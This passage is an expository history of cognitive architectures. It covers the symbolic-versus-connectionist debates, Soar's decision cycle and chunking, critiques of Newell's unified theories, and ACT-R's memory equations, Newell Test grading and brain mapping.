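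In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon gave the reason for assigning symbols this role. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can designate an object, which means the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. An expression can also designate a process that the system can carry out, which is how a program stored in memory can run.

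Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that someone could organise any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent. They presented this as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it to the theory that living things consist of cells, which guided what biologists looked for long before anyone knew what cells contained.

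Marr's top level describes a task and explains why addition suits shopping, whereas Newell's knowledge level describes a particular agent. If the cashier wrongly believes that milk costs £4, the knowledge-level prediction is £7, although the theory of addition is unchanged. The middle levels also differ. Marr's describes an algorithm for one ability, and the algorithm need not use symbols. Newell wanted to separate the programs that people learn from the fixed architecture that runs them, and Marr's scheme has no separate level for this distinction. This matters for a unified theory because someone could give a full three-level account of vision and another of arithmetic without showing that one mind could do both.

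### The dispute over neural networks

Researchers used these schemes to argue against each other in the 1980s, when connectionists proposed neural networks as theories of the mind. In 1985, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described a network that stores many memories in the same set of connections. After learning about several dogs, it can respond strongly to a typical dog it has never encountered, because the features the dogs share have strengthened the same connections. It can also recall individual dogs it has encountered often.

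Broadbent, whose theory of switching between ears Newell had discussed, objected in *A Question of Levels* (1985) that this was a proposal about implementation. A system that stored its record of each dog in a separate place and combined the records when needed might produce the same results. He held that psychological theories belonged at Marr's computational level, and that behavioural experiments could not show whether the underlying storage was spread out or separate.

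In their reply, *Levels Indeed!*, Rumelhart and McClelland placed their network at Marr's middle level. Like other psychologists' models of memory, the network specified how people represent information and what processes store and retrieve it. Experiments could therefore test it against those models. They added that rules and concepts might be only approximate descriptions of what networks do, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If so, the details of the network would affect behaviour wherever the approximation failed.

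Rumelhart and McClelland's answer to Broadbent's charge about levels seems right, but he still had a point about evidence. Two models at the middle level can mimic each other, as Townsend's did, so a good fit to behaviour would not show that people store memories in shared connections.

Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn argued differently in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), starting from what they called the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If thoughts are expressions made of symbols, this is easy to explain, because both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. But a network could have a separate unit for each thought, and nothing would stop it from having only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a connectionist network either lacks structured symbols and leaves systematicity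 unexplained, or has them and only implements a symbolic architecture.

Paul Smolensky tried to escape this choice by giving networks a different kind of structure. He represented each person and each role as a list of numbers, and assigned a person to a role by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other. Suppose John is (2, 1), the girl is (1, 3), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Making John the lover gives 2, 2, 1, 1, and making the girl the loved one gives 1, −1, 3, −3. Adding these two lists gives 3, 1, 4, −2, the activity of four units that together represent "John loves the girl". Reversing the roles gives 3, −1, 4, 2.

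No single unit represents John, but the network can still compute who the lover is. It averages the first pair of numbers, 3 and 1, to get 2, and the second pair, 4 and −2, to get 1. The result, (2, 1), represents John. Smolensky concluded that thoughts can have parts even if those parts are not symbols the system manipulates. In his view, the exact laws of thought apply to the activity of the units, and symbolic rules describe thought only approximately.

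In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that parts of this kind are not really present in the network, so they cannot cause anything. That objection is hard to assess, since the network can recover the part that stands for John from the pattern and use it. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, when he needed to show why minds have to be. This objection is fair, but it also applies to symbolic systems. A production system can have a rule that builds "John loves the girl" and no rule that builds "the girl loves John." Both sides need a further assumption about how the system acquires its abilities.

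### What the brain could settle

Anderson thought someone could in principle open the brain and see whether it used pictures or propositions, but he did not expect this to happen. The best available evidence was that the left half of the brain seemed better at verbal tasks and the right half at spatial ones. But he pointed out that both halves might store propositions and differ only in the procedures they apply to them.

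Marr gave the brain a larger role than Fodor and Pylyshyn did. He connected the anatomy of the nervous system mainly with the hardware level, but once he had worked out what a stage of vision had to compute, he looked for cells that could compute it. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that facts about neurons could explain how the brain carries out a mental process but revealed little about what the process is.

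Connectionists expected more, and one of their arguments was about speed. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise an object or a word in about half a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Many artificial intelligence programs needed far more. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that a symbolic system can also do many things at once. Production systems, for example, can compare all their rules with working memory in parallel, so the argument counts against long chains of steps but not against symbols.

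Smolensky placed his models between symbols and the brain, and did not claim that their units were neurons. He said that too little was known about how the cortex works to build the models directly from neural data.

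## Soar as a unified theory and the objections to it, 1987 to 2007

In the spring of 1987, Newell gave the William James Lectures at Harvard, which he published in 1990 as *Unified Theories of Cognition*. He was carrying out the third remedy he had suggested in 1973, a single program for many tasks. The program was Soar, which he had been building since the early 1980s with his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

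Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* admits that Soar was in many ways a "weak vessel" for the lectures. It could hardly interact with its surroundings, and most of the psychological models that used it were unfinished. But Newell hoped other researchers would build competing theories, because he thought cognitive science needed several and was not ready to settle on one.

### One mind and many constraints

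Newell's argument starts from the fact that the same person types, reads, remembers and plans. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) compares psychology to a jigsaw puzzle in which each small theory cuts up its own part of the picture. Two theories may cut up the same part differently, so the pieces may not fit together. Newell held that the only way to find out whether they do is to try to assemble the whole picture.

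The main benefit of trying to build a unified theory is that each task limits what a theorist can assume about the others. Suppose one person explains typing by assuming that retrieving a fact from memory takes 10 milliseconds, and another explains reading by assuming that it takes 50. Each explanation may fit its own data, but they can't both be right if typing and reading use the same memory.

Lehman and colleagues give the example of a Soar model of the NASA Test Director, who talks to the rest of the launch team while preparing a space shuttle. Its builders reused an existing Soar model of language, in which the sound of speech fades quickly and the listener has to work out the meaning word by word. The new model therefore had to process each message as it arrived. The model of language had to change too, because nobody had designed it to process speech during other tasks.

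The fact that each person has one mind supports less than Newell wanted. Lehman and colleagues concede that the mechanisms behind one ability need not be behind all the others, as long as the mechanisms are compatible. A mind with separate machinery for vision, language and movement could meet that condition. The Soar group chose to look for the smallest set of mechanisms that could serve all of cognition, but that choice does not follow from having one mind.

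### Time bands

Newell also used timescales to connect his theory with the brain. He divided human activity into four bands, which *Psychologically Inspired Symbolic Cognitive Architectures* (Ludwig, 2005) summarises roughly as follows.

| Band | Duration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Up to 10 milliseconds | A neuron fires |
| Cognitive | 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds | Someone recalls a name or presses a button |
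| Rational | Minutes to hours | Someone plans a journey |
| Social | Days to months | A team completes a project |

The durations come from building each kind of step out of several faster ones. A neuron takes about a millisecond to respond, and a small circuit of neurons that exchange signals takes about ten. Newell assumed that the mind accesses symbols at this speed. A deliberate choice requires several accesses, so it takes about 100 milliseconds. Ludwig's example of such a choice is remembering that your dog is called Baxter and settling on that answer, not counting the time to say it. A simple action such as pressing a button involves several choices and takes about a second.

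A person who responds within a second has time for about ten choices in a row, or a hundred memory accesses. Connectionists had derived a similar limit of a hundred steps from the speed of neurons. A model that needs a thousand successive choices to produce a one-second response is wrong about how people do the task, even if it makes all the same errors people make.

Based on the bands, Newell and colleagues also advised researchers to look for the architecture in very fast responses, which leave people little time to adapt their behaviour using what they know. Over minutes or hours, people can work around many of the architecture's limits, so their behaviour mostly reflects their goals and knowledge.

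But the connection with the brain is loose. Newell's figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, so "about 100 milliseconds" could mean anything from roughly 30 to 300. The 40 milliseconds per digit in Sternberg's memory experiment could be one fast choice or a few memory accesses. The bands also don't indicate which parts of the brain do what. Newell and colleagues defined an architecture by its functions because computer science had shown that very different machinery could perform the same functions.

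### How Soar makes a choice

Soar treats every task as movement through a problem space, which consists of possible situations, called states, and actions, called operators, that change one state into another. In chess, the states are positions and the operators are legal moves. Soar chooses one operator after another until it reaches a goal state, such as checkmate.

Soar's long-term memory is a production system. In each decision cycle, all the rules that match working memory fire at once. The facts they add may cause more rules to match and fire, and this continues until no new rules match. The rules propose operators and can indicate that one operator is better than another. After the rules have finished firing, a fixed procedure compares the proposals and selects an operator. Lewis, Huffman and colleagues (1990), in *Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition*, assume that each access to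 long-term memory takes about 10 milliseconds and a full decision cycle about 100.

This procedure is Soar's control structure, a component that Newell had in 1973 found missing from most psychological theories. Unlike his early rule language PSG, Soar retrieves all its knowledge about the current situation before making a decision, so the order of the rules doesn't matter.

Sometimes the proposals don't determine what Soar should do next. Two operators may seem equally good, or Soar may lack the knowledge to carry out the operator it has chosen. This is called an impasse. Soar automatically creates a subgoal of finding the missing knowledge and pursues it in another problem space, using the same decision cycle. If it reaches another impasse there, it creates a further subgoal. When it finds an answer, a process called chunking saves the answer as a new rule, so that Soar can avoid the same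 impasse in future.

### A pitcher learns a rule

Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with a baseball pitcher who has to throw either a fast ball or a curve ball. The batter is left-handed and the day is windy. The pitcher's rules propose both pitches but don't indicate which is better. On a rough count, Soar needs six decision cycles:

1. Soar can't choose between the pitches, so it creates a subgoal of breaking the tie.
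2. A rule suggests remembering how each pitch has worked before, and Soar opens a problem space for recall.
3. Soar copies one feature of the situation into the new space, that the batter is left-handed. This does not bring back any memories.
4. It copies another feature, the wind. The two features together trigger a memory of a windy game in which a left-handed batter hit a fast ball for a home run, which is about the worst result for a pitcher.
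5. Soar decides to use this memory to evaluate the pitches.
6. The memory counts against the fast ball, so Soar selects the curve ball.

At 100 milliseconds per cycle, this takes about 0.6 seconds. Soar picks the features at random, so it might copy an irrelevant one first, such as the score, which would take longer.

To create the chunk, Soar checks which parts of the original situation it used to reach the answer. The new rule is that if both pitches are possible, the batter is left-handed and the day is windy, the curve ball is better. The score isn't part of the rule because Soar didn't use it. The next time this situation comes up, the rule fires during the first cycle and Soar chooses the curve ball in about 0.1 seconds, without remembering the old game.

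The model is now faster, but it may not be a better pitcher. Its new rule generalizes from a single game, and the fast ball might have been a good choice that happened to turn out badly. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may apply in situations where it gives the wrong answer.

### Chunking and practice

Newell also used chunking to explain why practice makes people faster. The time a task takes tends to follow a power law, T₁n^(−α), where T₁ is the time on the first attempt, n is the number of attempts and α is usually about 0.4. If the first attempt takes 10 seconds, the tenth takes about 4 and the hundredth about 1.6. Chunking can produce a curve like this because the first chunks cover small parts of the task that recur often, so they are soon useful. Later chunks cover larger and rarer combinations, and each saves less time on average.

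In the 1990s, chunking was Soar's only way to add to long-term memory. Lehman and colleagues assumed that all human learning depended on it, including learning from instructions and by analogy. Because Soar never deleted rules, they explained forgetting as the result of new rules preventing old ones from firing. These claims were strong, and specific enough for critics to test.

### Evidence from the first models

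Lewis and colleagues described the state of the evidence in 1990. Each of their models was the same Soar program with different knowledge.

One model, by Tony Simon, completed series of letters such as A, B, A, C, A, ?. It estimated how often the pattern repeated, divided the letters into groups and reread the series for relationships between the groups. It solved ten of the fifteen series that Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky had used in 1963, and the five it couldn't solve were among the hardest. For the ten it solved, the number of decision cycles it took to find the pattern corresponded closely to how difficult people found each series.

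This is relative complexity evidence in Pylyshyn's sense, but it comes from only ten problems, and any program that handles simple patterns before complex ones might produce a similar ranking. The model also learned during the task, but nobody had yet compared its learning with people's.

Bonnie John's model simulated 67 seconds of a programmer searching a help system for a graphics command, or about 670 decision cycles. Most of the programmer's behaviour looked like a routine skill, with goals divided into smaller goals. But the programmer also opened three help texts that didn't help and changed search strategy twice. To account for this, the model could interrupt its current task to evaluate new items on the screen. The simulation covers only one person for about a minute, and a model can reproduce one episode closely without being able to predict another.

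The language model, NL-Soar, was meant to read 200 to 300 words a minute, a typical reading speed. This leaves only 200 to 300 milliseconds per word, or two or three decision cycles. When NL-Soar encounters an unfamiliar construction, it checks grammar and meaning one constraint at a time, which is much too slow. Chunking combines the checks into rules that work in parallel, so it can process similar phrases at full speed later.

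By 1990, NL-Soar covered about 75% of the grammar in a textbook outline of English, but it could interpret only simple instructions. In a very small test, about half the rules it learned applied to particular words, and most of the others to particular kinds of phrase. It could transfer only some of what it learned to new sentences, so a fluent reader would need a huge number of rules.

Laird and Rosenbloom describe another Soar program that learned more than 10,000 rules without slowing down, so a large memory was not necessarily a problem. But even a single rule can take a long time to match if it is complicated. If a rule has to find five related objects and there are ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations to consider, which is hard to reconcile with a memory access time of 10 milliseconds. Lewis and colleagues had themselves concluded that Soar's memory was "computationally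 unrealistic", and Soar researchers were trying out more restricted kinds of rule.

Laird also used Soar to control robots. One stopped its wheels as soon as it detected an obstacle, using a single rule that fired without deliberation. When it had time for a full decision cycle, it could use all its knowledge about the situation, and when that was not enough, it could stop to plan. The robots showed that one control structure could support reflexes, choices and planning, although they were not models of people.

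### How much credit belongs to the architecture

The most rigorous results were predictions of how long people take to respond to a signal, choose between responses, or type. The modellers did not adjust any parameters to fit the observed times. But as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge, this part of the theory came mostly from earlier research on how people use computers. Its success is therefore only weak evidence for impasses and chunking, which are more distinctive of Soar.

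Other models had far more freedom. Newell and his student Thad Polk helped develop a tool for fitting models whose settings are choices between pieces of knowledge or procedures, as in many Soar models. They used it on models with more than ten billion possible combinations of settings. When a model like this fits the data, it is hard to tell whether the fit comes from the architecture or from the combination of settings the modeller found.

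Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that the knowledge in a Soar model was often ad hoc, which made it hard to identify what the theory itself had contributed, though they added that all of psychology had this problem. Overall, they called Soar's coverage "quite patchy" and thought a wait-and-see attitude was justified.

### The commentaries and reviews

In 1992, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Newell's summary of his book with responses from other researchers. Suppes, in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, called the book a great pleasure to read but doubted that problem spaces explained much. He compared them to a "particle-space hypothesis" in physics, which would just be a decision to describe everything in terms of particles. Physicists make progress only when they add specific assumptions about how the particles behave.

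Suppes was right that problem spaces alone did not rule out much. Soar made some specific assumptions, including its decision cycle and its fixed set of impasses, but a modeller still had to decide which problem spaces a person used. Lehman and colleagues admit that Soar allows many ways of dividing the same knowledge among problem spaces, and that the division affects what the model learns.

Suppes also thought the book said far too little about language, a subject on which he estimated that more than 10,000 articles had substantial data. Newell had listed ways in which Soar resembled human cognition, such as pursuing goals, being easy to interrupt and learning without understanding how it learns. Suppes pointed out that animals without language share most of these traits.

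Later work on NL-Soar partly answered this criticism. Richard Lewis used NL-Soar to explain why people struggle with sentences like "Without her contributions failed to come in." Readers take "her contributions" as a unit, and then can't make sense of the rest. The sentence is grammatical when read as saying that contributions failed to come in without her. This was a real result about language, but it covered only a small part of the literature Suppes had in mind.

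Suppes's other main complaint was that Newell had little to say about probability. Soar could represent one pitch as better than another, but it could not easily represent that a fast ball succeeds 80% of the time. In the example above, a single home run made the pitcher prefer the curve ball, even if twenty other fast balls had worked. People often have to act on uncertain information, so this was a serious omission from a theory of all cognition.

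Suppes suggested that the mind might instead consist of many distinct modules, only a few of which used problem spaces. Marvin Minsky and Michael Arbib, two of the book's reviewers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1993, also favoured theories with many interacting parts. Minsky had described the mind as a society of simple agents with different skills. Arbib described it as a set of cooperating processes that researchers could try to locate in the brain.

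Soar already had some separate parts, because perception and movement ran alongside the decision cycle. A theory with many modules still has to explain how they share information and what happens when they disagree, so Newell's demand for a control structure applies to it too. But that demand does not imply that all the modules work by the same mechanisms, which is the part of Newell's view that Minsky and Arbib had most reason to reject.

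### The cognitive decathlon

Steven Vere, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed in another 1992 commentary that theories like Soar should compete in a "cognitive decathlon", with each system judged on its total score across many events. Losing one event, such as chess, to a specialised program would not matter, just as a decathlete doesn't have to outrun the world's best sprinters.

Newell wanted researchers to play "Anything you can do, I can do" with their unified theories, each trying to match what the others' theories did well. He compared this to a high jump in which the qualifying height rises as the record improves. ACT*, an earlier architecture by John Anderson, had set the first height, and Newell thought Soar had cleared it. He cared less about which theory was ahead than about which ones covered enough to qualify.

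Both ideas reward theories for breadth, which the usual experiments on single tasks do not. Scoring would be difficult, because a system could win many events by methods that people don't use. Judges would have to compare its errors and response times with human ones. They would also have to decide how much language should count compared with, say, typing, which could change who wins. In *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, Anderson and Lebiere (2003) later tried to make scoring less subjective by attaching measures to Newell's own list of requirements.

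Newell died in July 1992. *Symposium In Memory of Allen Newell* said that there had been significant progress but that no theory had yet come close to the full breadth or richness of human cognition.

### Cooper and Shallice's critique

In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, the psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice examined both Newell's general argument and Soar itself. They accepted that unified theories were possible, but argued that such theories needed rigorous testing and great care about method, and that Soar had not had enough of either.

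They compare Soar with the grand theories of the 1930s because both could be adjusted to fit a failed prediction. Suppose an experiment finds that pitchers make the choice described above in 0.3 seconds instead of the predicted 0.6. A modeller could remove some steps from the recall of the old game and leave the architecture unchanged. If pitchers took a full second, the modeller could add steps. Hull's theory had allowed similar adjustments because its internal responses couldn't be measured.

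Soar's defenders could answer that not every change is possible, because the extra steps have to fit the decision cycle and the same knowledge may have to work in other tasks. This is a good answer when modellers reuse the knowledge, as they did in the model of the NASA Test Director, but it is much weaker when each model has its own knowledge, which was more common in 1990.

They also object to irrelevant specification. A modeller must fill in every detail before a program will run, but many of those details are not meant as claims about the mind. The pitcher model copies features of the situation in a random order, one per cycle, though Lehman and colleagues note that Soar could produce the same general behaviour in many other ways. If the predicted response times depend on copying one feature at a time, an experiment that contradicts them might only show that the modeller made an unlucky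 programming choice.

The architecture has the same problem. Early versions of Soar made a new copy of the state at each step, but around 1990 its developers switched to modifying the existing state. The change might be a new hypothesis about how people keep track of a situation, or just better programming. Unless the developers specify which, nobody knows whether data from people could count against it.

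Cooper and Shallice concluded that Soar was also "ill specified" as a theory. This is compatible with the complaint about too many details, because a complete program can come with a vague account of which of its parts matter. One remedy is to list the psychological claims separately from the program, then change the other details and see whether the predictions stay the same. If they don't, the theory depends on details that are not among its intended claims.

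They were equally critical of the empirical evidence. They called Soar an impressive body of research but concluded that as a unified theory it did not "stand up to close scrutiny". Their judgement applied to Soar as it was in the mid-1990s and leaves open whether a better-tested architecture could do what Newell wanted.

### Architectures as research programmes

Newell had already given a general answer to critics who wanted to reject a theory because of its failures. He compared theories to graduate students. Once a department has admitted them, it tries hard not to fail them, because it is better for everyone if they become productive. Laird and Rosenbloom report that when data didn't fit his theory, he would say, "Now that's interesting." He preferred to change a theory to fit such data, if possible, rather than discard it.

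The danger is that a theory that can always be changed can never be shown to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, so that it can be falsified. Newell appealed to another philosopher, Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists were often right to keep a theory after a failed prediction. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

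Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core of assumptions its members agree to protect and a belt of other assumptions they can change. It is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after they happen. In Soar, the hard core might include problem spaces and the decision cycle, and the belt might include what a model knows about baseball.

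In *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, Cooper (2007) defended architectures against the charge that they are unscientific because no single experiment can falsify them. He argued that this need not matter if their developers follow broadly Lakatosian principles, knowing which assumptions to protect (the negative heuristic) and having a plan for improving the rest (the positive heuristic). But he found that Newell's own work on Soar followed these principles only loosely.

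This defence is more useful than Newell's because it places obligations on the theorist. If the developers identify the hard core in advance, critics can see when the developers have abandoned part of it. Critics can also ask whether a change to the belt has led to correct predictions beyond the result that prompted it. Listing the many tasks that Soar can perform would not show whether it has.

### What Soar has gained since

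In the 1990s, Soar had one long-term memory and one learning mechanism. From the 2000s, Laird and his students at the University of Michigan added several more. Soar now has a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory for snapshots of past situations. It also has a system for mental imagery and can learn from rewards.

These additions address weaknesses that appear in the pitcher example. Lehman and colleagues had to hand-code the memory of the old game as a rule in the model. With episodic memory, Soar can store the game when it happens and later search for it using the wind and the batter as cues.

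Learning from rewards also partly answers Suppes's point about probability. Soar can now attach a number to each operator and adjust it much as the slot-machine model described earlier does. Suppose the value of a fast ball is 0.8, the value of a curve ball is 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the batter hits a home run off a fast ball, and this counts as a reward of zero, the fast ball's value falls to 0.72. The pitcher still prefers the fast ball and would switch only after it failed several times.

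Whether this counts as progress depends partly on which claims belonged to the hard core. If the core included the claim that people learn only by chunking, Soar's developers have given up part of the theory Newell defended. The claim would also have been specific enough to fail, which counts in favour of the original theory as science. If the core included only problem spaces and the decision cycle, it has survived.

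Lakatos's other test is harder for Soar to pass. If Soar is to be a unified theory of human cognition, its new memories must also predict something new about how people remember and learn. They make Soar a more capable program, but much of the work on them aimed to build intelligent agents rather than explain experiments on people.

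## ACT-R and the Common Model of Cognition tested against brain images, 1998 to 2026

Much of the work on Soar went into building agents, but the developers of its main rival, ACT-R, gave priority to experiments on people. John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University started this line of theories in 1976, and in 1998 he and Christian Lebiere published a book on the version from which later ones descend. From about 2000, Anderson's group also compared ACT-R models with brain scans. Newell had defined an architecture by its functions without specifying which parts of the brain carry them out, but the ACT-R tutorial of 2011 defines ACT-R as "a theory of the structure of the brain at a level of abstraction".

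### Rules and buffers

ACT-R consists of modules that each do one kind of job. There are modules for seeing, hearing, speaking and moving the hands, one for the current goal, and one for declarative memory, which stores facts. A later addition, the imaginal module, keeps track of a problem as it changes, such as a half-solved equation. Facts take the form of chunks, small bundles of values such as "addition, 3, 4, 7". (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.)

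Each module has a buffer that holds one chunk at a time. Production rules can read the buffers but not the rest of a module, so a fact in declarative memory has no effect until the module puts it in the buffer. ACT-R checks all the rules against the buffers at once, but only one rule fires, which takes about 50 milliseconds. If several match, ACT-R usually selects the one with the best record of reaching the goal quickly. Random noise in the selection means the others sometimes fire instead.

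Suppose someone has to say the answer to 3 + 4. One rule matches the goal and starts a memory search for an addition fact containing 3 and 4. The memory module puts that fact in its buffer, and a second rule sends the 7 to the speech module. The two rules take 100 milliseconds in total, plus the time for the search and the speech. With practice, ACT-R merges them into one rule that triggers saying "7" as soon as the goal is 3 + 4, without the memory search.

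An ACT-R model can fire only one rule at a time, so it can't add and multiply simultaneously as fast as it can do either alone. It also needs at least 100 milliseconds to press a button in response to a visual stimulus. An experiment in which people easily beat these limits would count against the architecture.

### Memory activation and retrieval time

How quickly the memory module finds a chunk depends on the chunk's activation. Part of this comes from how often and how recently the person has used the fact. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the equation as

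B = ln(Σ tₖ^(−d))

where tₖ is the time in seconds since the kth use and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5. Each use makes a contribution that shrinks as time passes, and B is the natural logarithm of the total.

If someone used a fact 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago, those uses contribute 1/√10, 1/√100 and 1/√1,000, or about 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032. Their sum is 0.448, so B is about −0.80. The most recent use contributes about 70% of the sum.

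ACT-R converts activation A into a retrieval time of Fe^(−fA). F and f both default to 1 in the settings listed in *Run ACT-R Simulation*, so with no other source of activation, the fact takes 1/0.448, or 2.23 seconds, to retrieve. *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020), a set of notes on an ACT-R tutorial, sets F to 0.4, which gives 0.89 seconds. The equation therefore determines how much slower one retrieval is than another, but a modeller who chooses F separately for each experiment is not really predicting the times themselves. Anderson and Lebiere reported in 2003 that their undergraduates were building models that predicted absolute times without estimating any parameters, which is a much stronger test.

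For a fact that someone has used only once, the equations make retrieval time proportional to T^d, where T is the time since that use. If d is 0.5, retrieval after 1,000 seconds should take √10, or about 3.2, times as long as after 100 seconds. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999) used a function of this form, plus a constant for the time spent on everything other than retrieval.

Recalling a fact also counts as using it. One second after the person in the example recalls the fact, its activation has risen to 0.36, and another retrieval would take 0.28 seconds (with F at 0.4). If the person leaves the fact alone for a day instead, its activation falls to about −4.6. With the tutorial notes' threshold of −2 and noise level of 0.5, the chance of recalling it then drops from about 92% to less than 1%.

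The situation can also add activation. Suppose a person who hears "3" is four times as likely as usual to need the fact 3 + 4 = 7, and likewise for "4". Each cue has a strength of ln 4, or 1.39. ACT-R divides a fixed amount of attention between the two cues, so each gets a weight of one half and together they add 1.39. This raises the activation from −0.80 to 0.58 and cuts the retrieval time from 0.89 to 0.22 seconds.

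The "R" in ACT-R stands for "rational". Anderson argued that forgetting is useful because a fact unused for a long time is less likely to be needed again. He interpreted B as the logarithm of the odds that the person will need the fact. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial from outside the ACT-R community, complains that the literature uses terms like "log odds" without proving that they fit the quantities. In the example, odds of 0.448 to 1 correspond to a probability of 31%, but the same calculation gives 78% if the times are in minutes instead of seconds. B still works as a measure of memory strength, because F can be adjusted to offset the change of units, but it can't be taken literally as log odds without some further constant. *Understanding ACT-R* also objects that no single text defines ACT-R completely, and that parts of the definition, including the decay rate, change from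 source to source without explanation.

### The Newell Test

Anderson and Lebiere thought psychologists paid too much attention to how well a theory fits particular experiments and too little to whether a mind that worked that way could function. In their 2003 article on the Newell Test, they took twelve criteria from a list Newell had published in 1980 and proposed how to grade a theory on each. They then graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, by which they meant neural networks of the kind Rumelhart and McClelland had made popular.

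| Criterion | Question for grading | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute anything a computer can, but with failures? | Mixed | Better |
| Real time | Can it respond as fast as people, given its own timing assumptions? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does it produce useful behaviour in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
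| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it draw everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Language | Is it ready to take a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what phenomena such as subliminal perception are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it produce the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
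| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities change? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it bear on evolution and on other animals? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its components map exhaustively onto brain processes? | Best | Worse |

The grades rank each theory's strengths against its own weaknesses, so the table can't show which theory is better at anything. Every theory gets one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst". Anderson and Lebiere first planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. When reviewers asked them to include a second theory, they switched to rankings because they didn't think they should judge a contest between their own theory and someone else's.

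ACT-R did best on real time because every step in a model takes a definite amount of time. Connectionists often had to use an arbitrary formula to convert the activity of a network's units into response times.

To satisfy the brain criterion, a theorist would have to assign every component of the theory to a brain structure and then show that the structure performs the same computation as the component. Anderson and Lebiere thought too little was known about the brain to do either fully. They gave connectionism its highest grade on this criterion because connectionists had a well-developed position on how the brain produces thought, although critics doubted that real brains learn the way the networks do. For ACT-R, they had only a rough list of brain areas, a few imaging studies, and an earlier program that implemented parts of ACT-R as a neural network.

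### Objections to the test

The journal published the article with commentaries. The philosopher Joseph Agassi thought that Anderson and Lebiere were begging the question, because nobody had tested whether Newell's criteria were the right ones. Claire O'Loughlin and Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that connectionism was a set of tools for building theories and shouldn't be judged as a single theory. Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord declared the whole computational approach dead. They also complained that ACT-R's developers responded to serious challenges by adding to the system, which made it hard to falsify.

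Richard Young objected to the measure of flexible behaviour because a system either can or can't be programmed to compute anything, whereas people find some things easier than others. He proposed asking how "compliant" a model is, meaning how far the modeller lets the architecture determine what happens. If a model fits the data and the modeller had to add little, the architecture deserves the credit, but it deserves much less if the modeller had to force it to behave that way. This is a useful answer to the question about credit that the early Soar models raised, though Young didn't offer a way to measure compliancy.

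McClelland and three colleagues objected more specifically to an ACT-R model of how children learn the past tense. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed" for a period, and later "went" again. In the model, the child either recalls a verb's past tense or applies a general rule that adds "-ed". The child overuses the rule after discovering how widely it works, then returns to irregular forms such as "went" as repeated use strengthens the memories of them.

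McClelland and colleagues pointed out that 59% of irregular English past tenses end in a "d" or "t" sound, as "kept" does. In a neural network, the connections that add the "t" sound to "like" also help add it to "keep". In the ACT-R model, "kept" comes either from memory or from the rule, so its partial regularity doesn't help the model produce it. They also worried that pursuing twelve criteria at once would distract theorists from the close study needed to reveal mismatches with data.

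Anderson and Lebiere conceded that their model treated the sounds of words too simply. To those who wanted a verdict, they replied that every theory is an approximation and that the test was meant to find where each one needs work. They also said that any final list of criteria should put accurate predictions first, perhaps with half the total weight.

In their most important reply, they distinguished two senses of "unified". A theory can be unitary, explaining everything from a few principles, or integrated, explaining how one brain does many different things. They said that Soar and McClelland's approach were both attempts at a unitary theory, and that ACT-R's developers had given up this aim to make progress on Newell's criteria. They asked readers to imagine explaining breathing and digestion from the same small set of principles. Giving up the unitary aim makes ACT-R less vulnerable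 to Minsky and Arbib's doubts about a single mechanism, but it also lets theorists add a module whenever the existing ones fail.

### Predicting brain scans

In another commentary, Hongbin Wang and colleagues denied that a theory as abstract as ACT-R could map onto brain structures at all. Anderson and Lebiere answered with imaging studies from their own group.

The researchers first assign each module to a small region of the brain. In *A central circuit of the mind*, Anderson, Fincham and colleagues (2008) assigned retrieval from memory to a region low on the side of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They assigned the imaginal module to a region of the parietal cortex, towards the back, and the goal module to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface where the brain's two halves face each other. They assigned the choice and firing of rules to the caudate nucleus,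 part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

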